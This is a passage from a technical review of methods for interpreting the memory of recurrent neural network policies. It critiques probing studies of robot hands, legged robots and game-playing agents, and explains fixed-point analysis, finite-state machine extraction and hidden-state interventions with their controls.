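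*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unnatural and best solved by a pure memoriser, because they give each word a single random label, whereas in real language a word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task and so looked unselective, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone. A representation that identifies each word very clearly makes memorising easy, so low selectivity does not prove that the real variable is absent.

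*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by the number of bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, instead of by accuracy. A probe that memorises needs a long description, so it scores worse. The score also depends less on the probe's settings than accuracy does.

For robot controllers, a linear probe is the better starting point because the network's next layer also begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it could directly use any variable the probe can read. If only a nonlinear probe succeeds, the information is there, but judging how much the probe contributed requires keeping the probe's hidden layer small and running a control task.

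Comparison with a baseline cannot show that a network uses the information decoded from it. In a hierarchical reasoning network, removing decodable variables had no effect. Researchers have also decoded plans from networks playing Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, but showing that a network follows these plans requires an intervention.

### OpenAI's robot hand

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, October 2019) describes an LSTM policy that OpenAI trained to manipulate a cube with a five-fingered hand. The study combined probes with a direct test of the policy's memory. The policy learned entirely in simulation, where every environment had its own physics, and the training algorithm widened the range of conditions as the policy improved. On the real hand, the best version completed a full sequence of 43 moves in two of ten trials.

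The policy received the positions of the fingertips, the cube's position and orientation, and the angles of its faces, but not the cube's size or weight. Akkaya and colleagues wanted to know whether the policy worked out such properties as it went along and kept them in memory. They studied the Rubik's cube policy and another that turned a plain block to a target orientation.

Their probes each had one hidden layer of 64 units. Each took h + c, the sum of the LSTM's hidden and cell states, and predicted the probability that a parameter was above average. The sum is a compact input, but different pairs of h and c can have the same sum, so a probe given both separately might have found more. They took states from steps 1, 30, 60 and 120 (9.6 seconds into a run) and tested the probes on newly sampled environments.

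At step 1 the accuracy was close to chance. It then rose quickly for cube size, passing 80%, but stayed at 50 to 60% for cube mass. Akkaya and colleagues took the rise as evidence that the policy was inferring useful facts about its environment and storing them.

The hidden state does seem to encode cube size, but the rise in the probe's accuracy is weaker evidence of memory than it appears. The baseline was random guessing, not a probe on the current observation. Once the fingers have closed around a cube, the current distances between the fingertips reveal its size. The near-chance score at step 1 doesn't rule out this explanation, because the hand had barely begun to handle the cube. A probe on the fingertip positions at step 60 would have shown how much memory added.

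The chance level for the mass scores is unclear. Akkaya and colleagues describe drawing each parameter uniformly from its range. For the plain block, that range was 23 to 179 g, and the cut-off between light and heavy was 78 g, well below the middle. Uniform draws would make about 65% of the blocks heavy, so a probe that always answered "heavy" would beat the accuracy they report. The real draws were presumably more balanced, but they could have removed the doubt by reporting the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

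A comparison of four block policies partly makes up for the lack of an untrained network as a baseline. A probe could decode the block's size at step 60 more accurately from policies trained on a wider range of environments, with accuracies of 68%, 75%, 79% and 83%. Training therefore changed what a probe could decode, but the better policies did not necessarily have better memories. They may have handled the block more skilfully, and a firm grip would also make its size easier to infer from the fingertips.

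### Why cube mass was hard to decode

Akkaya and colleagues attribute the gap between size and mass to what each task requires. They suggest that a larger cube makes turning a face harder, while a heavier one makes less difference. They also found more information about mass in the block policy than in the Rubik's cube policy. The block policy flipped the block by tossing it, so it needed to avoid using too much force, whereas the Rubik's cube policy moved its cube more deliberately.

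An alternative explanation is that mass is harder to sense. The policy received no force or weight readings, so it had to infer mass from how the cube moved. This explains the difference between the two policies equally well, since tossing an object reveals more about its mass than turning it slowly. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in which a robot lifts an uneven bar and the tilt shows where its centre of mass lies. A robot that never lifted the bar would not get that evidence, whether or not it needed it.

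One way to decide between these explanations is to train a separate recurrent network to predict mass from the same sensor recordings. If it reaches 90%, the recordings contain the information, but the policy did not keep it in a form that the probe could read. If it also stays near 55%, the sensors were probably the limit, and the probe's low score is not evidence of what the policy needed.

The blind navigation robot provides clearer evidence of selective memory. Wijmans and colleagues found that its memory mostly lost detours that led nowhere and kept the parts of the house that mattered for reaching the goal. Difficulty in sensing cannot explain this loss, because the network received the robot's position at every step, including on the detours.

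Akkaya and colleagues also trained a predictor to place cube size in one of eight equal bins. With no information about size, its predictions would have an entropy, or uncertainty, of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Their entropy fell by about 0.9 bits in under five seconds and eventually levelled off near 2 bits, equivalent to four equally likely bins. Akkaya and colleagues concluded that the policy stores only as much as it needs to act optimally, but the plateau could equally reflect the limits of the sensors. The predictor had also trained only on states from 4.8 seconds into a run, so it could have missed further gains if the network encoded size differently later. Finally, entropy measures the predictor's confidence rather than how much information the network stores.

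### Wiping the hand's memory

To test whether the policy relied on its memory, Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the cube, bringing a different face to the top, up to 50 times. The first flip took longest, and the average time then fell to about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less. They averaged only trials that reached 50 flips, because difficult environments would otherwise have dropped out of the later averages and made the policy seem to improve.

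After the 10th and 30th cube flips, the researchers reset the network's hidden state and changed nothing else. The next flip took significantly longer, and flip times then fell again. Since the physics had not changed and the cube was still in the hand, the loss of memory must have caused the delay.

However, the slowdown was much smaller than the original 1.6 seconds. Akkaya and colleagues attribute this to the cube's random starting position in each trial, which made the first flip harder for reasons unrelated to memory. The delay after a reset is therefore the better estimate of how much time the memory saved. Failures were common at the start of trials but stayed close to zero after a reset.

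Resetting the hidden state erases everything in it at once, including any record of the cube's size, its friction or the movement in progress. The resulting delay shows that the policy used something in that state, but does not link the delay to any variable that the probes decoded. A more specific test would patch in the state from a run with a larger cube and check whether the fingers opened too wide.

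Another experiment changed the simulated physics at the same two points but kept the hidden state. Flips slowed down again, and the hand was more likely to fail than after a reset. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy was still acting on what it had learned about the old physics. If so, outdated information was worse than none, which would be good evidence that the contents of the hidden state mattered. But a sudden change in the physics could also make the hand drop the cube directly, regardless of what the hidden state contained.

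### Terrain and contact in legged robots

In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained a controller for a four-legged robot that had no cameras and sensed only its joints and body motion. They froze the controller and trained a decoder to reconstruct the terrain, the foot contacts and outside forces from one of its intermediate layers. When the left front foot struck a step, the decoder's estimate of the ground height ahead of the front legs rose and became more uncertain. Lee and colleagues call this a strong sign that the controller builds an internal representation of its surroundings and uses it to make decisions.

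The controller was a temporal convolutional network, which has no recurrent hidden state. Each time it ran, it processed a fixed window of measurements from the last two seconds and recomputed its estimate of the step. That window still included the collision. The result is therefore evidence about what a network can extract from recent measurements, but not about what a recurrent network keeps in its hidden state.

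Decoding also could not show that the network used the stored information, but two other experiments came closer. Controllers with shorter windows of past measurements failed more often at steps, especially when the hind legs reached them. Lee and colleagues also calculated how sensitive the commanded foot height was to each past measurement, and found that measurements from the moment of collision still influenced it while the robot climbed. The collision record evidently affected the action, though the network could have responded to it without estimating the shape of the terrain.

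A decoder trained on a frozen controller can show that learning to walk was enough to make terrain decodable, provided that nothing else in training encouraged it. Lee and colleagues never trained their controller through the decoder, but they did train it to match a teacher network's internal summary of terrain and contact as well as its actions. The teacher had perfect information about the terrain, so this imitation pushed terrain information into the layers that fed the controller's actions.

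Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, used a GRU to combine a robot's joint readings with a map from cameras or laser sensors. They trained the network both to imitate a teacher's actions and to reconstruct the true terrain from its internal "belief state". Good reconstructions are therefore expected. They show that the robot's sensors provide enough information and that the network can hold it, but not that training for walking alone would have led the network to keep it.

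Changes in the decoded terrain after unexpected contact can still be informative. Miki and colleagues placed a foam block in front of the robot. Its sensors showed a solid obstacle, and so did the decoded terrain at first. When the foot sank in, the decoded height dropped, and it stayed low after the foot had left the foam. The map still showed a solid block and the foot was no longer touching it, so the correction must have come from memory. With a transparent block, the decoded ground rose on contact. Because the belief state also receives the current map directly, decoded terrain that differs from the map is much better evidence of memory than decoded terrain that matches it.

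Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SleepWalking*, combined both approaches in a humanoid robot that walked without a view of the ground. They trained an LSTM policy by reinforcement learning while also training it to predict the robot's motion and the surrounding terrain one step ahead. Then they froze the policy and fitted ridge probes to successive layers, using separate environments for training and testing. At the last hidden layer before the action, the probes reached an R² of 0.54 for terrain heights and 0.66 for the forward slope.

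The reconstruction task did not directly train that layer, so terrain information had persisted into the part of the network that produces actions. But the layer takes its input from a shared layer that the task did shape, so some of the information could have passed through without affecting the action. The probes also predicted the network's own reconstruction of the terrain (R² of 0.92 for heights) much better than the real terrain. This is expected because the network computes the reconstruction from its own activations, while the real ground includes details that the robot has not yet sensed.

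The decoded slope took time to settle. It rose to 0.175 radians when a foot first hit a stair, while the true value was about 0.3. It overshot to more than 0.5 within half a second, then moved back towards the true value once the robot was standing on the first step, about a second after the collision. The estimate evidently built up over several contacts, as one would expect of a recurrent memory.

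Pan and colleagues also trained the same LSTM on reward alone, without the reconstruction task, and it performed worse than the full version. Reconstruction therefore helped the robot learn to walk, but it may have done so by improving the network's features in general, and the finished policy may not rely on a terrain estimate. Fitting the same ridge probes to the reward-only network would show how much terrain information a policy stores when it is trained only to walk.

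## Describing how the hidden state changes over time

Listing the variables that can be decoded from a hidden state describes the network's memory at one moment, but an explanation of the mechanism must also show how that memory changes from one moment to the next. Suppose a probe can read the number of completed lifts from the hidden state of the block-lifting robot, and an intervention confirms that the policy uses this count. These results would not explain how the network holds the count at two while the arm travels back to the block, what event changes it to three, or why small disturbances in between don't alter it.

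Anyone with the network has the update function f and all its weights, but a function of several hundred numbers is no easier to understand than the activations it produces. Researchers therefore look for a simpler account of how f changes the state: where the state comes to rest, which states it moves away from, and which inputs push it from one resting state to another. Unlike a list of variables, this account also predicts what would happen from states the network has never visited.

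### Fixed points

The simplest resting place is a fixed point, a hidden state that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. A single unit is enough to show how fixed points store information. Take a unit with no input and the update

h(t+1) = tanh(1.5 h(t))

Three values satisfy h = tanh(1.5h): 0, about 0.859 and about −0.859. The slope of the curve at each value determines whether nearby states move towards it or away from it. At 0 the slope is 1.5, so a small displacement grows by about half at each step. A unit that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.15, then 0.22, then 0.32, and after ten steps it has reached 0.85. At ±0.859 the slope is about 0.39, so each step shrinks a small displacement to about 39% of its size. The unit therefore stores one bit, because it settles at the positive or negative value depending on the sign it started with.

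An input x can change the bit if the update becomes tanh(1.5h + x). A single pulse of −1 moves the unit from 0.859 to 0.28, which is still positive, so it climbs back to 0.859. A pulse of −2 moves it from 0.859 to −0.61, and it then settles at −0.859. The unstable fixed point at 0 is the threshold between the two stored values. If the weight were 0.9 instead of 1.5, 0 would be the only fixed point and would be stable, so the state would decay to 0 after any pulse and the bit would be lost.

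Nobody can find the fixed points of a network with hundreds of units by plotting a curve. Running the network until it settles finds only the stable ones and misses the thresholds. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, turned the search into a minimisation problem. For a network that updates in steps, the quantity to minimise is

q(h) = |f(h, x) − h|²

This is the squared distance that the state would move in one step, and it is zero only at a fixed point. The method has five steps:

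1. Choose a constant input x, such as zero.
2. Run the trained network on its task and save many of the states it visits.
3. From each saved state, adjust h by gradient descent until q stops falling. The weights stay fixed.
4. Keep the points where q is close to zero and discard duplicates.
5. Work out how small displacements from each point grow or shrink.

For the single unit, a search that starts between about −0.44 and 0.44 ends at 0, although the unit itself would move away from 0.

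### Reading memory from eigenvalues

The fifth step is linearisation. Close to a fixed point h*, the network behaves almost like a linear system:

h(t+1) − h* ≈ J (h(t) − h*)

The Jacobian matrix J contains the slope of every unit's next value with respect to every unit's present value. Along each eigenvector of J, one step multiplies a displacement by the corresponding eigenvalue λ, so the displacement shrinks if the size of λ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and make the displacement rotate as it shrinks or grows. A point where displacements grow in some directions and shrink in others is a saddle.

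The size of an eigenvalue also gives the length of the memory, because n steps multiply a displacement by λ to the power n. The number of steps until about 37% is left is

τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

| Size of λ | Steps until 37% is left |
|---|---|
| 0.39 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |

Eigenvalues also show how long fast units can hold a value when they excite each other. Suppose two leaky units with T = 5 each keep 80% of their own value at every step and add 19% of the other's. The Jacobian has eigenvalues of 0.99 and 0.61, so the sum of the two activations lasts about 100 steps, while their difference fades in about two.

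### What fixed points revealed in trained networks

Sussillo and Barak first applied the method to a network of 1,000 units that had to store three bits. Each of three inputs carried occasional pulses of +1 or −1, and each of three outputs had to show the sign of the latest pulse on its matching input. Starting from 600 states the network had visited, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of three bits. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the other two had four unstable directions and no obvious use.

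The saddles acted as thresholds, like 0 for the single unit. Sussillo and Barak sent the network pulses of increasing size to switch it from one memory to another. Larger pulses brought the state closer to the saddle, until one was large enough to carry it past and the state settled in the new memory. Nobody had built these points into the network, which had only learned to produce the right outputs.

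Fixed points can also explain rhythmic output. Another of their networks produced a sine wave whose frequency depended on a constant input. They held the input at each of 51 values in turn and, for each value, found a fixed point in the middle of the loop that the hidden state traced. Each fixed point had two unstable directions, along which the state spiralled outwards. The rotation speed calculated from the eigenvalues closely matched the frequency of the output, even though the state circled far from the fixed point.

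These fixed points exist only for a particular input, but a robot's observations change at every step. The researcher therefore has to choose a constant input, perhaps zero or a typical observation from one stage of the task, and different choices can give different fixed points.

A network's memory only has to last as long as the task requires. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units to output the average of the last two pulses, which requires storing two continuous values. A perfect solution would be a plane of fixed points. Their search found only two true fixed points, along with a sheet of points where the state moved very slowly. The drift along the sheet became visible in simulations of 1,000 seconds, but a typical run took about 30 seconds, so slow points worked as well as fixed ones for this task. A search that accepted only exact fixed points would have missed the sheet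 that stored the two values.

Sussillo and Barak warn that they deliberately chose simple tasks and that the method may work less well on others. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, describe two practical problems. The search finds a set of points but does not show which one governs the network at a given moment. And if a researcher runs the linear approximations in place of the network for many steps, errors build up until the simulated path diverges from the real one. To address these problems, they train a linear model alongside the network, with a third component that picks the point to linearise around. This gives much smaller errors, but the extra training terms also shape the recurrent network. The method is therefore useful for building a network that is easier to explain, but not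 for explaining an already trained policy.

### A line attractor in networks that judge reviews

The clearest example of a readable mechanism comes from networks that classify text. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks to classify reviews as positive or negative. Each network processed a review word by word, and a weighted sum of its final hidden state determined the classification.

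Their main example was an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. With the input set to zero, they found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a single curve. At each point, one eigenvalue was very close to 1. A state off the curve therefore moved quickly onto it, then hardly moved along it. Such a curve is called a line attractor, and it can store a continuous value as a position. Here the position was a running total of the evidence. Words like "amazing" pushed the state towards one end, words like "horrible" towards the other, and neutral words had little effect. The output weights pointed along the curve, so the verdict depended on this total.

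Linearisation turns this picture into a formula. The effect of a word x on the hidden state k steps later is approximately

λᵏ (ℓ · Bx) r

Here Bx is the immediate change that the word makes to the state, and B is the Jacobian with respect to the input. The vector ℓ measures how much of that change will last, and r is the direction along the curve. The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. The average review was about 175 words long, so its first word would keep about 84% of its effect along the slowest mode until the end, but only about 17% along each of the next two. The running total was therefore almost the only information that could last from the beginning of a review to the network's prediction.

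Maheswaranathan and colleagues found much the same mechanism in LSTMs, GRUs and two simpler kinds of recurrent network, on three datasets. The hidden states of untrained networks given the same reviews varied along many more dimensions, so the simple structure came from training. The account also connects how a word changes the state, how long the change lasts and how it affects the output, as an account of a mechanism should.

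Adding up evidence does not fully explain the network's behaviour, because word order also matters. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words of each review, and accuracy fell by about 4%, close to the level of a model that only adds up a score for each word. To explain the drop, they looked for the words that most changed the network's response to whatever came next. Words such as "not" and "extremely" pushed the state off the line, and it took 5 to 10 steps to return. During that time the network responded differently to a word like "good". The usual PCA plot had hidden these excursions because the first two principal components did not capture them.

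Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then added simple versions of these effects to the word-adding model, which recovered more than 90% of the recurrent network's advantage. Rebuilding behaviour from an explanation is a demanding test of that explanation, because omitting anything important lowers accuracy.

### Limit cycles in recurrent policies

A robot's actions change what it observes next, whereas the words of a review stay the same whatever the network computes. Li and colleagues therefore studied the environment's state s and the hidden state h together, as one system with the joint state (s, h). They found that trained policies settled into limit cycles.

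Li and colleagues' policies played several episodes in a row on the same level. At the end of each episode the player went back to the start but kept its hidden state, so it could use what it had learned about the level. In one set of tasks the player moved through random mazes on a 10 × 10 grid and saw only the 3 × 3 cells around it. The other tasks came from Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with computer-generated levels. The researchers used vanilla recurrent networks (the simplest kind, without gates), GRUs and Mamba, a more recent recurrent architecture. They trained some by gradient-based reinforcement learning and others by evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and favour those that improve the score.

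After a few episodes, a policy typically found a good route and repeated it. Its hidden state then traced a closed loop in a PCA plot, for all three architectures and both kinds of training. PCA can produce loops from data that contain none, but Li and colleagues also measured the gap between the start and end of the loop in the full hidden state. The gap was only about 0.00001, so the loops closed there too.

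A closed loop is a limit cycle only if nearby states return to it. To test this, Li and colleagues ran each policy twice, with a tiny disturbance in the second run, and measured the distance d between the runs at every step. They then averaged

ln(d(t+1) / d(t))

over 1,000 steps. A negative average means that the disturbance shrinks. It was consistently negative for trained GRUs in the mazes and for trained GRUs and Mamba networks in the Procgen game Jumper, and positive for networks with random weights. The evidence for vanilla networks is weaker, because it consists of the loops without this test.

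Larger disturbances to the hidden state also faded quickly in the mazes and in most of the games. Recovery took much longer in Bossfight and Bigfish, where the player has to keep reacting to moving enemies or fish. Li and colleagues suggest that these games lack the short, repeating pattern of observations that pulls the state back.

### Did the repeated episodes create the loops?

That explanation for the slow recoveries also raises an objection to the main result. Every episode on a level starts from the same place, and a policy that has settled on a route receives the same observations in the same order each time. Almost any system in which the effect of the past gradually fades would settle into a pattern that repeats with those observations, even an untrained leaky unit with T = 5. If two copies of this unit started with different values, the difference between them would shrink by 20%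 at each step, and both would end up on the same closed loop. The unit would also pass the disturbance test, with a score of ln 0.8, or about −0.22.

A proof in the same study uses this effect to show that if the input repeats and the network shrinks differences between hidden states, the hidden state must converge to a loop with the same period as the input. By the same argument, the state would converge to a fixed point under a constant input. The cycle in the proof therefore arises from the network and the environment together, and the network need not be able to produce a rhythm by itself.

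Li and colleagues reply that repetition makes a loop possible but does not guarantee one that can sustain itself, because during play the actions along the loop must lead to the observations that drive it. They checked this by replaying a recorded sequence of observations to a trained GRU from 100,000 random hidden states. After 1,000 steps of warm-up, they kept the runs that had settled into closed loops and compared their actions with the recorded ones. Most of the loops included at least one wrong action, so they could not have sustained themselves in the real maze. Only a few tight clusters of loops had the right actions throughout.

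This answers part of the objection well. The same observations led to many different loops, so the loop the network settled into depended on its earlier hidden state as well as on the repeated episodes. But the recorded observations came from a policy that was already repeating a successful route, so at least one self-sustaining loop had to exist. It is also unsurprising that networks with random weights had none, because they would rarely choose the right actions even if their hidden states did form loops.

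The policies may cycle only because their tasks do. Li and colleagues acknowledge that tasks without episodes might lead to fixed points or chaos instead. Randomising the starting point in each episode while keeping the maze the same would test this directly. If the hidden state still returned to a recognisable loop, repeated observations could not fully explain the cycling.

### What the position of a loop encodes

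Li and colleagues also asked whether similar routes produce similar loops. They turned each route into a map of the grid, with values that were highest on the route and faded with distance from it. They summarised each loop by its centre, the average of its hidden states. The average discards the loop's shape, so they compared only where the loops lie in the space of hidden states.

They compared the two sets of numbers using canonical correlation analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of the loop centres and the weighted sum of the map values that correlate most strongly, then searches for further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. In every setting tested, the first ten pairs all had correlations above 0.7. For comparison, they generated random hidden states that would produce exactly the same actions. With these states, the correlations fell sharply after the first three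 pairs.

The comparison shows that the actions alone do not explain the match, but the observations still might, because the random states contained no information about what the player had seen. An untrained network given the recorded observations would also have different average states on different routes, and it might show some of the ten correlations too.

An injection experiment with the maze GRU gives stronger evidence. A policy that entered a maze with an empty memory usually took about 250 steps to settle on its best route. When Li and colleagues started it with a hidden state from a loop it had already settled into, it usually took about 50. It still took about 50 when they kept only the directions in the injected state that correlated best with the routes and randomised the rest. When they randomised those directions and kept the rest, it took about 250 again. The policy therefore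 used the information in those directions to find its way.

However, the result would have been the same if the network had stored the route without using a cycle, so the experiment supports the claim about what the hidden state contains more than the claim about limit cycles. Injecting the state for a different route through the same maze would be a more specific test, since the player should then take that route.

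### Gait phases are not necessarily in the network

Walking and running also repeat, and biomechanics researchers divide them into phases, such as stance, when a foot is on the ground, and swing, when it is in the air. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, conclude that a policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, "internally acquires" such phases. They looked for the phases by clustering the policy's inputs, 17 measurements of the body's posture and velocity, rather than its hidden activations.

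The policy was also a feedforward network, with no memory from one time step to the next. It could get information about the phase of the stride only from the current posture and velocities. The clusters therefore describe the gait that the policy and the body produced together.

Yasui and colleagues recorded five runs of 1,000 steps and chose the number of clusters that made the next cluster easiest to predict from the current one. This divided the gait into ten phases, numbered 0 to 9. The runner usually went through phases 0 to 5 in order. From phase 5, in which it was in the air, it returned to phase 0 in 276 cases and continued to phase 6 in 244. In the longer cycle, it leaned further back, landed on its rear leg or both legs, and jumped again before returning to phase 0.

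To explain the branch, they fitted simple models that predicted the policy's actions from the body measurements. The body's pitching speed contributed more to the actions on steps that led to phase 6. They interpret this as the policy choosing its next phase according to the body's momentum. But a body that pitches faster will also land differently for purely physical reasons. Changing the pitch reading that the policy receives, without changing the simulated body, would show whether the policy's response affects the branch.

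The same group extended the analysis to a four-legged robot and a two-legged walker in *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (2026). This time they clustered each step's body measurements and actions jointly with those of the next step. These are again the policy's inputs and outputs rather than its activations.

Each phase's score was the probability of leaving it at a given step multiplied by the probability of moving to its most common successor at that step. The average was 0.85 for HalfCheetah, 0.46 for the four-legged robot and only 0.02 for the walker. The walker's score partly reflects how long its phases lasted, since it tended to stay in each one for several steps. A phase that lasted ten steps on average and always led to the same next phase would score 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the low score does not necessarily mean that the walker's phases followed one another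 irregularly.

To test whether a recurrent controller keeps track of the gait phase on its own, a researcher would need to record its hidden state before and after interrupting the rhythm of its input, for example by holding the joint readings constant. If the hidden state kept cycling at about the same speed, the network would be generating the rhythm itself, whereas if the cycling stopped, the rhythm would have depended on the moving body.

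### Extracting a finite-state machine

Some memories are easier to describe as a short list of states than as a set of fixed points. The block-lifting robot needs only four states: zero, one, two and three lifts. A finite-state machine is such a list plus rules for moving between the states. In a Moore machine, each state also has an action attached, and the next state depends on the current state and the latest observation.

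Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extracted Moore machines from trained recurrent policies. They trained two small networks, one to compress and reconstruct the policy's hidden states and the other to do the same for its visual features. The compressed codes could contain only the values −1, 0 and 1. They then inserted both networks into the policy, so that its hidden states and visual features had to pass through these codes. If this lowered the policy's score, they retrained it to imitate the original.

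They then ran the policy and listed every code that occurred. Each hidden-state code became a state of the machine, and each transition in the recording became a rule. Finally, a standard algorithm merged states where this didn't contradict any recorded transition. On artificial tasks with a known solution, the merged machine matched the smallest correct one in 11 of 12 cases.

Some of the machines for Atari games were tiny. One for Pong had 3 states and 10 kinds of observation, and played perfectly. Each observation always led to the same next state, regardless of the current one, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy reacted to the current image and needed no memory. The machine for Bowling, by contrast, had only one kind of observation. The policy ignored the screen and had learned a fixed opening followed by a repeating series of actions.

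Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found these minimal machines hard to interpret because they merged situations that looked quite different to a person. They returned to the larger machines and simplified only the drawing, for example by showing a long unbranched sequence as a single arrow. The states that remained were decision points, where the next state depended on the observation. One machine for Pong had 384 states but only two decision points.

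They then deleted all but one of the branches at each decision point and ran the machine again. Its score stayed the same in all seven Atari games, although it no longer used any input from the screen. So a Pong policy that had seemed to need only the current image could also play without it.

Both descriptions are correct for the recorded games. These versions were deterministic, so the same actions always produced the same images in the same order. In the recordings, the current image and the number of elapsed steps therefore carried the same information, and a machine could use either. If the ball started from a different position, the two would no longer match, and a machine that ignored the screen would probably fail.

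Extraction can also lose rare but important behaviour. The original Breakout policy scored 773, but the extracted versions scored between 377 and 423. After clearing the first board, the player has to press a button to continue, and the compressed policy failed to press it. That situation was too rare in the training data for the compression networks to reconstruct it well. Scores for Space Invaders also fell, from 1,820 to between 1,040 and 1,430. An extracted machine that plays worse than the original policy can at best be used to explain the situations it handles correctly.

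The method works less well when the environment varies from run to run. On Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task, Danesh and colleagues obtained machines with about 1,400 states. Deleting unnecessary branches left more than 1,300 states and about 200 decision points, far too many for a person to follow. Full merging reduced the machines to 41 and 19 states, but their scores fell from 180 to 165 and from 205 to 147.

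A finite-state machine is also a poor fit for a memory that varies continuously, such as the running total in the review networks. Compression would cut the line attractor into segments, and their number would depend largely on the size of the compressed code. A researcher who extracts a machine should therefore repeat the extraction with codes of several sizes. If a robot counts lifts, the same four states should appear each time, but if it stores a continuous quantity, a larger code will tend to produce more states.

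## Changing the hidden state to test an explanation

A finite-state machine that counts lifts might describe the block-lifting robot neatly, but it would still only summarise recordings of which hidden states occur with which actions. If the policy uses its count, the arm would have acted differently given the same camera image and a different count. The direct way to test this is to change the count in the hidden state and run the policy again.

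Suppose the policy's next action depends on a weighted sum w · h of the hidden state h. A probe may read a variable perfectly from a direction at right angles to w, but the variable has no effect on that action. It could still affect later actions if the recurrent update moves it into a direction that affects the output. Tracing this through the weights over dozens of steps is hard, whereas changing the variable and rerunning the network shows the effect directly. In a simulator, the researcher can also keep the starting position and all the random numbers the same, so any difference in behaviour must come from the change.

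### Seven ways to change a hidden state

| Operation | What the researcher does | What a change in behaviour can show |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting | Returns the whole state to its starting value | The policy relied on something in memory |
| Zero ablation | Sets chosen units to 0 | The policy needed these units not to be 0 |
| Mean ablation | Sets chosen units to their average over many runs | The policy needed these units to vary |
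| Removing a direction | Subtracts the part of the state along one direction | The policy needed what varied along it |
| Adding a direction | Shifts the state along one direction | The shift is enough to produce the new behaviour |
| Patching | Copies all or part of the state from another run | The copied part holds a difference between the runs that affects behaviour |
| Freezing | Holds all or part of the state constant | The policy needed that part to change |

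Resetting the hidden state is the least precise way to test an explanation. When Akkaya and colleagues reset the hidden state of the network controlling their robot hand, the next flip of the cube took longer, but the reset could not isolate any one variable as the cause.

Zero and mean ablation can give very different results. If a unit always stays between 4.9 and 5.1, only the variation within that range can carry information. Setting the unit to 0 moves it 25 times the width of the range, which may severely disrupt later units. Setting it to 5 removes the information and otherwise leaves the network close to normal. But the mean is not always a safe choice. The one-bit memory in the previous section settled at about +0.859 or −0.859. If both values are equally common, their mean is 0, the unstable threshold between them, which the unit never holds in normal use.

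Removing a direction suits distributed codes, in which no single unit holds the variable. If u is a direction of length 1, the new state is

h′ = h − (u · h) u

The two-unit policy stored the side of a hidden block (s) and the state of its gripper (g) as A = s + g and B = s − g. The side lies along (1, 1), so removing that direction erases the side and leaves only the gripper state, with A = g and B = −g. Adding (2, 2) to the hidden state instead changes "left, full", stored as (0, −2), into "right, full", stored as (2, 0). Researchers call this kind of addition steering. If the policy uses the stored side, the robot should now lift the right-hand cup.

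A researcher can patch the hidden state without knowing the direction. Copying the whole state from a run that differs only in which side the block is on should have the same effect. If the two runs also differ in timing or posture, the patch copies those differences too.

Freezing part of the hidden state tests whether that part has to keep changing. Han and colleagues held their upper level constant and found that the simulated robot drove to the matching target. For the block-lifting robot, holding the count at one should make the arm keep lifting indefinitely. Freezing the entire state would be less informative, because it might also stop whatever tracks progress within a single lift.

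A recurrent network can undo a change that the researcher makes only once. The one-bit memory returned to its old value after a small pulse and flipped only after a larger one. A single weak intervention may therefore have no lasting effect, even on information that the network uses. For this reason, researchers often repeat the change at every step, although this pushes the network further from its normal operation.

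### Controls

Almost any large enough disturbance to the hidden state will affect behaviour, so the researcher has to show that the effect depends on which directions were removed. If the test removes three directions, the control removes three random ones. The random directions may still do less damage because they contain less of the variance. In a state with 100 units, a random direction contains on average 1% of the variance, whereas a direction found by a probe might contain 30%. In that case, it helps to add a second control that removes a similar amount of variance to the test.

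When the test adds a vector, the control adds random vectors of the same length. The control needs many of them because a single random vector may happen to point in an influential direction.

The most demanding control is to predict the specific new behaviour before the run, but the prediction has to be unlikely to come true by chance. If a robot has only two cups to choose from, a disturbance that makes it choose at random will still produce the predicted choice half the time.

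### Zeros and random vectors in latent reasoning

A language model with a recurrent step shows how much the choice of control can matter. In *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to switch between two ways of reasoning about mathematics problems. It usually writes its reasoning as text, but after producing a special marker it runs several "latent" steps, in which its last hidden state replaces a word as the next input.

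To test whether the latent steps contributed to the answers, the researchers changed the hidden state passed on at every latent step. They focused on problems the unmodified model had answered correctly using latent steps, so its accuracy on this subset was 100% by construction. Replacing the hidden state with zeros lowered accuracy by 66.7 percentage points. Replacing it with a random vector of the same length lowered accuracy by 9.5 points, and skipping all the latent steps lowered it by 19.0.

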